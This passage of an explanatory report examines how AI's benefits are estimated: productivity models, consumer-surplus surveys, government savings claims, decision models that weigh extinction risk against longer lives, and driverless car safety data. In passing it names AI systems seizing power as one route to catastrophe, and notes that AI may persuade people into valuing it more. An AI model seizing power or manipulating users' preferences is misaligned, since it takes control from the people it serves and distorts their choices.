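| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% over six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% over six years |

Aghion and Bunel's estimated gain is about ten times Acemoglu's. Their first two inputs, which determine how much of the economy AI will reach, are 3 and 2.2 times as high as his and together make the result 6.5 times as large. Their third input, how much AI saves once people use it, is 1.5 times as high, and labour's share barely differs. So these economists disagree mainly about how much of the economy AI will reach. Trials like Noy and Zhang's measure only the saving, so running more of them would do little to settle the disagreement.

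AI companies have different evidence, drawn from what people ask their systems to do. Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without its help. Claude put the average saving at 80%. If the whole US economy adopted AI over ten years, savings of that size would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity, or about 1.1 points to total factor productivity. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Anthropic's inputs with Acemoglu's. Both apply to around a fifth of all wages, but AI makes tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in Acemoglu's estimate and 9 to 12 times as fast in Anthropic's. Anthropic also has no equivalent of the 23%, reasoning that people wouldn't use Claude for a task if it weren't worth it.

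On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's time estimates correlated with the true durations almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (0.44 compared with 0.50). But the estimated savings leave out the time people spend checking and correcting the results after the conversation ends. Anthropic (2026) has since scaled down each saving by how often Claude succeeds at the task, which reduces the 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2. If the tasks that AI can't speed up also hold back the rest of a job, the figure drops to between 0.6 and 0.8.

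A footnote to the same analysis shows that the estimate depends heavily on how often a task must appear to be counted. Anthropic's researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a new sample of a million conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced their earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have given about 5 points a year.

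*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives an even larger estimate, based on an experiment with consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. It projects that better models will raise productivity on such tasks by 175.1%, and uses Acemoglu's formula to calculate a gain for the whole economy of 19.9% × 175.1% × 57%, or about 20% over ten years. The calculation leaves out the share of tasks worth automating, and including Acemoglu's 23% for that share would cut the gain to 4.6%. It also uses the rise in output, although the formula requires the saving in cost. Someone who produces 175% more per hour spends 64% less time on each task, and replacing 175.1% with 64% in the original multiplication gives about 7%. The logarithms that Korinek and colleagues use, which suit large savings better, give 11.5%.

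The OECD's forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year is in the middle of the academic range. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, assumes a lower figure of 0.1 points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

Productivity statistics do not yet show clearly how much AI has raised productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on US productivity looks small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reviewed the evidence up to March 2026 and thought that revised figures were starting to show gains from AI. Economists can disagree because the statistics record productivity with AI, and they have to use a model to estimate what it would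 have been without AI. New technologies can also take years to affect productivity, so a small effect now doesn't rule out a large one later.

### The value of tools that people use for free

Productivity statistics miss most of what people gain from a free chatbot outside work, because GDP counts goods and services at the price people pay. Economists measure that gain as consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay. They can estimate it by asking people how much money they would accept to give the product up. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) used this method online with large numbers of people.

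Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw a single amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. A yes to $50 shows only that the person values a month of AI at $50 or less. But because different people saw different amounts, the researchers could fit a curve S(p), the share of users who would refuse p dollars and keep their AI. The average value per user is the area under that curve:

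average value = ∫ S(p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

This came to $124.50 a month. Multiplying it by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year for the United States, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a later survey by the same team, which puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, who found a surplus of $97 billion in 2024, when the main AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States.

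Users differ widely in how much they value AI. Half of them would give it up for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. The method counts each of those who refused as valuing AI at exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 (12% of $500) of the $124.50 average, or nearly half the national total. If their true average were $1,000, the total would be about $255 billion instead of $172 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore think their figure may be too low. It could also be too high, because the choice was hypothetical and people may ask for more than they would really accept.

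The question also covers only the case where one person loses AI for a month while everybody else keeps it. A student might want $200 to give up a chatbot that classmates still have, and much less if the whole class gave it up. Nearly half of the users in the survey also use AI for work, so part of the $172 billion may also be included in productivity estimates, and the two can't simply be added. The researchers don't subtract harms such as compulsive use or lost expertise.

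### Public-sector savings and headline trillions

Governments and companies also publish benefit figures with much less evidence behind them. In 2025 the British government committed to a large increase in spending on digital technology and AI in public services. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* reports that the government estimated possible savings of up to £45 billion a year. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) notes that the government cited no source for this figure, which covers digitisation in general, not only AI. About £36 billion of it reportedly comes from making public employees more productive.

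The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the effects of data and AI, criticised claims about AI productivity in a briefing in May 2026. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the evidence for these claims is often weak, yet a single estimate can influence decisions worth billions of pounds. Most of the studies the institute looked at measured only time saved or costs cut. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* reports that they tend to overlook factors such as service quality, staff wellbeing and the cost of introducing the technology.

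These omissions can change the answer. If AI saves a social worker half an hour a day on notes, the council spends the same on wages unless it employs fewer social workers. The social worker might use the half hour for longer visits to families, a benefit that a study of costs wouldn't record, or might spend it correcting the notes. In either case, the council has to pay for the software and the training.

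Consultancies produce the largest estimates. In 2023 McKinsey said that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, based on the total potential value of 63 uses. This isn't a forecast, because it doesn't account for how many firms will find each use worthwhile or how soon. Acemoglu's calculation accounts for this with the 23%, and dropping it would raise his 0.66% to 2.9%. But McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* finds it unlikely that AI explains Britain's recent productivity growth, most of which came from industries that use little AI.

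The £45 billion figure shows that careless estimates of AI's benefits, and not only of its risks, can influence policy. The institute criticizes benefit figures for much the same reason that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize extinction probabilities, since they all object to governments relying on numbers whose basis nobody can examine.

### Rigorous answers to a narrower question

The same five tests that the catastrophe estimates faced give these results:

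| Estimate | Precise definition | Stated model | Inputs from data | Honest range | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace and medical trials | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task-based productivity estimates | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Consumer surplus of generative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| British government's £45 billion | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

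A trial doesn't need a model because it compares people with and without the tool, and other researchers can repeat it. The productivity estimates get only part marks for data because they depend heavily on judgments about how much of the economy AI can reach and how much of that is worth automating. They are also weak on ranges. Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios, but Acemoglu's and Arnon's main results are single figures, and readers see the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's only if they compare the papers. Researchers could check the consumer surplus figure by paying people to actually give up AI for a month.

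Even so, the first three kinds of estimate are better than any of the catastrophe estimates, because none of the catastrophe estimates got its main inputs from data. Economists have not neglected the benefits of today's AI.

The complaint about imbalance is mostly about transformative AI, but most of these figures assume roughly the AI of 2023 to 2025 and look about ten years ahead. Anthropic's calculation holds AI's abilities fixed for all ten years. Arnon's leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly objects that Acemoglu sets aside AI's effect on research in one sentence, although a mild speedup in research could double productivity growth.

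Better inputs wouldn't fix this, because the formula can't describe an AI that transforms the economy. Suppose AI could do every task, every task were worth automating, and the labour cost of each fell to nothing. With labour's share at 57%, the formula would give 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, a one-time gain of 57%. An economy growing by 2% a year gains that much in 23 years without such AI. The result is implausibly small because Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, and because the formula has no term for new inventions or for diseases that AI might cure. Weighing AI's benefits against a 5% chance of extinction therefore requires another kind of model.

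## Where do models that weigh extinction against AI's gains get their benefit figures?

Models that can handle an AI this powerful usually start with a choice about whether to build it, when to launch it or how much to spend on making it safe. The person choosing is often an imaginary planner who wants people to be as well off as possible. In the model, the AI may kill everyone, and if it doesn't, it brings some gain. Mathematics can show which choice is best for any given risk and gain, but both figures have to come from outside the model.

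### Faster growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal the following year, studied an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but could also cause human extinction. His planner maximises expected utility, which here means the probability that humanity survives multiplied by how well off the survivors are. If the AI runs for T years, consumption grows at rate g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ, expected utility is proportional to

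e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u converts consumption into wellbeing. Running the AI for longer makes people richer but makes survival less likely. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, because from then on the lives at risk are worth more than the extra growth.

The starting values come from American data. A typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 10, and the AI is worth running for a while. With a 2% risk, the ratio is 5, which is below six, so the planner never switches the AI on.

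How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

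Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The US economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about AI, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

Jones's second model avoids the invented yearly risk. The AI now carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and the model gives the highest risk at which the planner would still use it:

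| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk unless people also live longer. In the middle row, if death counts as 0 and an average American's life today counts as 6, the ceiling is 7. A jump from 6 to 7 would be worth at most a one-in-seven chance of death, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, and on Jones's assumptions that is worth half of the gain, so the largest acceptable risk falls to 7.1%.

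In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. Their best case is a fully automated economy that a benevolent AI runs for people's benefit. Output then grows about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, which they assume grows at the pace of Moore's Law, historically 20–30% a year. That pace describes progress in computing, and it applies to the whole economy only if, as they also assume, machines can do all the essential work and shortages of energy or equipment never hold them back.

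Their conclusion resembles the lower rows of Jones's table. The planner would spend a lot to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if some of the risk can't be removed. This changes only if wellbeing has no upper limit, and even then the planner would spend a good deal on safety.

If there is a ceiling, the exact growth rate has little effect on the acceptable risk. In the middle row, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 4.9% with 10% growth, 3.2% with 5% growth, and about 6% with 25% growth, which is roughly the rate Growiec and Prettner expect. Economists disagree enormously about how much AI will add to growth, but settling that dispute would change these answers by only a few percentage points.

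### Longer lives

Halving the death rate has a much larger effect. In Jones's middle row, it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on wellbeing doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, and those years are in the same units as the loss from extinction, so the two can offset each other directly. Even if AI left growth at its usual 2%, the formula would give an acceptable risk of 26% with the death rate halved.

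The mortality assumption therefore matters more than anything else on the benefit side, and Jones didn't estimate it. He reasons that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would surely also produce medical advances, which is plausible, but the figure he uses, a halving of the death rate, is a round number. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would be about 10%.

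Longer lives can also justify a large risk of extinction even when future generations count. When Jones gives the future more weight and AI brings only infinite wealth, the acceptable risk in the middle row falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. The 91% depends heavily on the discount rate, which Jones set very close to the point where the value of the long-lived future becomes infinite. In his simpler example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

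Bostrom makes longer life the whole benefit in the simplest version of his model. He maximises the expected remaining years of people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

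(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The death rate of 20-year-olds is well measured, but it can't show whether an AI could give an 80-year-old the same chance of surviving the year. Bostrom calls the resulting life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but it is conservative only if the AI can stop ageing.

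The size of the gain matters less than one might expect. If success adds G years to the 40 that people already have, the break-even risk is G/(40 + G). The table shows how the results change as the assumed gain shrinks. Its last column gives delays from a second version of the model, in which people can wait while researchers make AI safer, though some people die in the meantime. The delays are for a risk that starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% of its current level each year.

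| Years gained | Life expectancy if AI goes well | Break-even risk of launching now | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 (Bostrom's assumption) | 1,400 years | 97% | 9 years |
| 680 (half of that) | 720 years | 94% | 9 years |
| 136 (a tenth) | 176 years | 77% | 13 years |
| 20 | 60 years | 33% | 30 years |
| 2 | 42 years | 5% | 68 years |

Halving the gain barely changes the result, and even a tenfold cut leaves a break-even risk of 77%. The same 77% applies if a successful superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are, because the expected gain is then 136 years. The result changes much more when the gain is small. Bostrom considers a gain of 20 years, in case AI cures many diseases but doesn't affect ageing. The break-even risk is then 33%, and the best delay is about three times as long as with 1,400 years.

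An average also hides large differences between people. If everyone gained 20 years, someone with five years left would break even at an 80% risk, and someone with 70 years left at 22%. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy.

He does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. He told a reader who had interpreted the simple model that way that it shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions, and that it ignores many important factors. He also writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

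The more elaborate versions add some of those factors. One reduces the value of later years by 3% a year. Another uses Bostrom's assumption that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. A third makes each extra year worth less than the one before, using a figure from health economics. Applied to the simple case, that last change lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%, but the research behind the figure concerns ordinary lifespans, and people might value their thousandth year quite differently. In many of these versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years so that safety researchers can study the finished system before its full launch.

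### What the lifespan model leaves out

DaystarEld objected in an online comment on Bostrom's paper that he had modelled one side of the delay far more carefully than the other. Bostrom models safety research as a moderate phase before the AI exists and four phases afterwards, each with its own speed. He runs eight scenarios and adds a version where safety tests give imperfect evidence about the danger. He gives two paragraphs and a sensitivity table to the possibility that doctors learn to extend life without superintelligence, but doesn't estimate how likely this is.

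The complaint is largely fair. There are two such tables, which show what happens if death rates fall to the 1,400-year level before launch. The best pause gets somewhat longer with 3% discounting, and can get much longer with 1.5% discounting when the initial risk is high. Bostrom writes that if people expected a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. So he agrees that the possibility could matter a great deal, but he doesn't give it a probability. He answered critics by saying that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far.

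Even a rough probability of long life without superintelligence would change the simple case, because any such chance reduces the gain from AI. If ordinary medicine had a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 49%.

Other critics reject how the model values outcomes. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only an act's effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the billions who would never be born after an extinction don't count as a loss. Bostrom adopted this view for the paper without endorsing it as the whole of ethics. In 2003 he had argued, from the opposite view, that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom worries that policymakers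 will ignore such disclaimers, and he calls the one about future generations "a kind of deniability clause".

Haggstrom also objects that the model counts people's years and not their preferences. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. A survey could test this guess, and the results would be a better input than the assumption that people want as many good years as possible. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that the paper doesn't discuss consent.

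Jones points out another value judgment, which his model shares with Bostrom's. Both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel extinction is worse, since it leaves nobody to carry on. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than either model allows, however large the gain.

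### Leaving AI's gains out

Some questions about AI risk can be answered without knowing what AI will be worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. The benefit in this calculation is survival. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

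How much of that money is worth spending depends on what it buys. If s is the share of income to spend, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. Jones takes a risk of 1% and supposes that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its level. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

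The full model gives larger amounts. Its main case assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk over the next decade, and that a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%.

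Those percentages depend on the ranges, so the 65.1% isn't the probability that such spending is worthwhile. If the main case assumes a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend falls to zero. The effectiveness of spending is the least certain input, because nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of extinction. The $10 million figure is much better supported, and if it is halved, the best amount is still 8.3% of GDP.

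Jones describes leaving out AI's own gains as cautious, since people who expected longer and richer lives would pay more to survive. That is right if the money makes AI safer without delaying it. But if safety measures postponed a cure for cancer, people would lose years of treatment, and the model doesn't count that loss. The model supports spending more on safety, but we can't use it to decide whether to slow AI down.

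*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does treat delay as a drawback. In the paper, an AI company divides its computing power among research that makes its models more capable (50% before any change in policy), research that makes them safer (5%) and serving customers (45%). A regulator wants more safety research and must take the computing power from one of the other two uses. The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and delaying each level of capability by at most 12 months.

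Taking computing power from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the research would have released when it ended. Gan finds that taking it from customers causes the smaller loss if they will receive more than about 64% of the computing power after the research ends. If they will receive less, taking it from research does. With a limit equal to about two months of customer service, taking the power from customers and using much of it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with.

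Gan states that both starting probabilities are scenario values. The benefits are closer to something observable, because AI companies know how much computing power their customers use. But Gan also assumes that the value customers get grows with the square root of the computing power they receive, so if they lose half of it, they lose about 29% of the value. The benefits include only services that customers would buy. The regulator's limit of two months of lost service is also an input, so the model can find the safest way to use those two months but can't show whether the limit is too high or too low.

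The economist Justin Wolfers compared the two sides without a model in his newsletter *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), where he told readers to "keep track of the zeros". He argued that Americans should be more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the money invested in it amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, whereas the stakes run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Valuing each of the world's eight billion people at the American figure of $10 million gives $80 quadrillion, which is consistent with the lower end of that range. Reaching a quintillion would require valuing each person at $125 million or counting people not yet born.

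However, investment in AI measures what people have spent on it, not what they would gain if it went well. Those gains could also be very large. AI Frontiers calculates that the highest and lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

### Assumed gains in careful calculations

| Model | What it optimises | Main benefit figure | Where the figure comes from |
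|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Expected wellbeing | 10% growth, death rate halved | Assumed |
| Growiec and Prettner | Human welfare | Growth of 20–30% a year | Borrowed from Moore's Law |
| Bostrom | Expected good years for people alive now | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | Death rate from data, its extension to everyone assumed |
| Jones on spending | Expected wellbeing of people alive now | $10 million for each life saved | Borrowed from US agencies |
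| Gan | Lowest chance of catastrophe for a set loss of service | Service to customers | Shares from a scenario, value assumed |

These decision models are careful, but they assume the benefits. The figures that come from data, such as the value of a life or the death rate of 20-year-olds, describe the world as it is now and don't measure what transformative AI would add. Jones acknowledges in his paper on growth that the answer depends on quantities nobody can measure precisely, and says he aims to show which of them matter.

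The risk figures in these models are no better supported than the benefit figures. Jones makes his up or draws them from a range, Bostrom tries starting risks from 1% to 99%, and Gan uses two scenarios. There are many surveys and forecasting tournaments about extinction and nothing equivalent about the gains, but people who put both into one calculation have had to assume most of the figures on each side.

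The models show that the most useful missing estimates are how likely AI is to extend life by more than a few years and how likely medicine is to do so without superintelligence. A better forecast of economic growth would change the results little if wellbeing has a ceiling, and so would a more exact lifespan if people are going to live for centuries. Forecasters could ask medical researchers for both missing estimates, using the methods they already use for extinction, but none of these models draws on such a forecast.

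## Are AI's benefits harder to estimate than a catastrophe?

One explanation for the missing estimates is that benefits are harder to estimate than disasters. Human extinction by 2100 either happens or it doesn't, so anyone can ask for its probability. AI's benefits would come through medicine, transport, education and thousands of other uses, and would be mixed with the effects of other changes over the same period. Estimating each benefit also requires a comparison with a world without the AI, which nobody can observe.

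### One treatment, four years early

An invented example shows how much an estimator has to work out for a single benefit. A disease kills 100,000 people a year. AI helps researchers find a treatment that would prevent 30,000 of those deaths each year, and it reaches patients in 2032 instead of 2036. AI's benefit is only the deaths prevented in those four years, or 4 × 30,000 = 120,000 lives saved.

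Most promising treatments fail, however. If this one has a 25% chance of working in people, the expected benefit is 30,000 lives.

Suppose other researchers bring out a different drug in 2033, without AI, that prevents half of the same deaths. From then on, the AI-assisted treatment saves only 15,000 additional lives a year. If it works, it saves 30,000 + 3 × 15,000 = 75,000 lives, so the expected benefit is 18,750 lives.

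Finally, the gain may not be due to AI alone. Suppose the researchers also needed a new laboratory technique, and would have finished in 2036 if they had lacked either the technique or the AI. Crediting each with the full 18,750 lives would add up to 37,500, twice the real gain. Splitting the credit evenly would give AI 9,375 lives.

| What the estimate takes into account | Expected lives saved |
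|---|---|
| Four years' earlier treatment | 120,000 |
| A 25% chance that it works | 30,000 |
| A rival drug from 2033 | 18,750 |
| Half the credit for AI | 9,375 |

The even split suits a table that adds up what different technologies have contributed, but not a decision about AI. If the laboratory technique exists regardless, a government that blocks the AI loses all 18,750 lives. But if either the AI or the technique would have been enough alone, removing just one would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual benefit of zero, even though losing both would cause a four-year delay.

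The estimate ranges from 3,000 to 48,000 lives saved, depending on whether the drug's chance of success is closer to 10% or 40%, whether a rival drug arrives immediately or never, and whether AI gets half or all of the credit. This 16-fold range is wide, but much narrower than the 250-fold disagreement about AI risk between the worried and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study.

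### Adding up many benefits

Separate benefits can overlap, so they can't always be added together. Suppose an AI screening system would save 40% of the patients with some cancer, and a drug found with AI would also save 40%. When both are used, the drug can only help the 60% whom screening didn't save. If it saves 40% of them, the total is 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 64%, rather than 80%.

The same gain can also appear in two sets of accounts. If a patient values a treatment at $250,000 and pays $50,000 for it, the patient is $200,000 better off and the company receives $50,000. Adding the company's revenue to the full $250,000 would count the $50,000 twice.

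GDP has the opposite fault, since it would include the $50,000 and miss the other $200,000. A cheap cure could even lower GDP if it replaced expensive hospital treatment. Ruan expects AI to widen the gap between GDP and actual benefit, because the price of an abundant digital good can fall towards zero while its benefit remains immense. Ruan would instead judge AI by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened otherwise, but leaves how to measure this to later work.

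Ruan also raises a problem for surveys that ask how much money people would accept to give up a product. AI systems can persuade people and change what they want. If an AI has made people want it more, their answers may overstate how much better it makes their lives.

### The delay before productivity rises

Even benefits that GDP includes can take years to appear. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve" for technologies used across the economy, such as electricity and computers. Firms have to redesign their work, retrain their staff and reorganise to benefit from these technologies. Accountants treat this spending as an ordinary cost, although it is an investment.

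If a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a day moves ten of them to reorganising its records for an AI system, output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are building something valuable. Two years later, all 100 might be back at their old jobs and making 115 units a day. On a graph, measured productivity would dip and then climb above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

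*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports that when Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected for such hidden investments, their estimate of 2017 productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure. It adds that the delay can last 20 to 30 years for the most important technologies. There is some evidence of the same pattern with AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data on early users of industrial AI, most of whom had disruptions at first and improvements later.

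The J-curve can also become an excuse. Productivity looks disappointing at the bottom of the curve, but it would look the same if AI weren't very useful. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* therefore goes too far in treating the delay as a definitive answer to people who ask where the returns are. Predicting when the gains should appear would help to tell the two cases apart, and the same paper predicts them at 24 to 42 months for individual firms. Investors have a further reason for caution, because *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that they may already be paying for gains the economy has yet to make, and that customers rather than shareholders may end up with much of the benefit.

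### Whether a catastrophe is any easier

Most of these difficulties also affect estimates of catastrophe. A decision about AI should depend on how it changes the total risk of extinction, and AI might reduce some other risks, for example by helping scientists stop a pandemic. Suppose AI itself carries a 5% risk of extinction. If it also cuts the risk from other dangers from 10% to 2%, the total risk falls from 10% to 6.9% (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). If it instead cuts the risk from other dangers from 1% to 0.5%, the total rises from 1% to about 5.5%. We therefore can't tell from a p(doom) of 5% alone whether AI makes extinction more or less likely.

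Asking about "doom" as a yes-or-no question makes an estimate easier to ask for but no easier to get right, because "doom" also covers many pathways, including engineered pandemics, wars and AI systems that seize power. These pathways overlap, and different policies would prevent them. Someone who answers "5%" has combined them all in their head without having to say how.

Forecasters could also answer yes-or-no questions about benefits, such as "Will cancer kill half as many people at each age by 2045 as it does today?" They could give one probability for a world with rapid AI progress and another for a world without it. The main difference is that benefits vary in size, whereas extinction kills everyone however it happens, so forecasters would need to answer several such questions with different thresholds.

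Estimates of benefits also have a large advantage because they can draw on early results. The first thousand patients to receive a treatment give doctors evidence about the next million, but there can be no early results for extinction.

### Driverless cars

Researchers carefully modelled one benefit of AI, fewer road deaths, before driverless cars were on sale, and part of their work can now be checked. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model built at RAND, an American research organisation, that calculates yearly road deaths in futures with and without driverless cars. The user chooses the inputs, which include how much people drive, how quickly driverless cars spread, how safe they are at first, and how fast they and ordinary cars improve.

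In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare two policies. One allows driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example:

| | Early sales | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than humans | Nearly perfect |
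| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this example. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios and found none in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run, though in some the two policies led to about the same number.

A rough calculation shows where the lives come from. The deaths avoided in a year are about

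deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 10% of miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent 370 deaths a year. At 80% of miles and 90% safer, they would prevent about 26,600. The early, imperfect cars would therefore save few lives directly. Most of the benefit of selling them early would come from bringing forward the time when driverless cars are both common and very safe. Kalra and Groves thought the cars would improve faster if more people used them, and that rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible.

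Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. On these measures the cars are about as safe as the "nearly perfect" ones in RAND's model, although driverless cars are still very rare.

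This weakens the case for the half-million figure, because RAND's two policies might lead to similar numbers of deaths if cars improve rapidly without widespread use. It doesn't show that waiting would have been better, because Waymo improved its cars while running a small commercial service, which is neither of the two policies. Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between them, because a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a car run by the company Cruise dragged one along the road in 2023, and both programmes later shut down.

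Waymo's figures also show how to estimate a benefit that nobody can observe. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.67. Multiplying the difference by 271.3 million miles gives the 841 prevented crashes that Waymo (2026) announced in September. Nobody can identify the prevented crashes, but the human crash rate used in the estimate comes from billions of miles of driving.

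The estimated benefit still depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. In San Francisco the human rate is 6.71 and Waymo's is 0.67, a reduction of 90%. If Waymo had used the Phoenix human rate of 1.95 instead, the reduction in San Francisco would have been 66%. The human rates also include drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars could be safer than human drivers overall without being safer than a careful, sober one.

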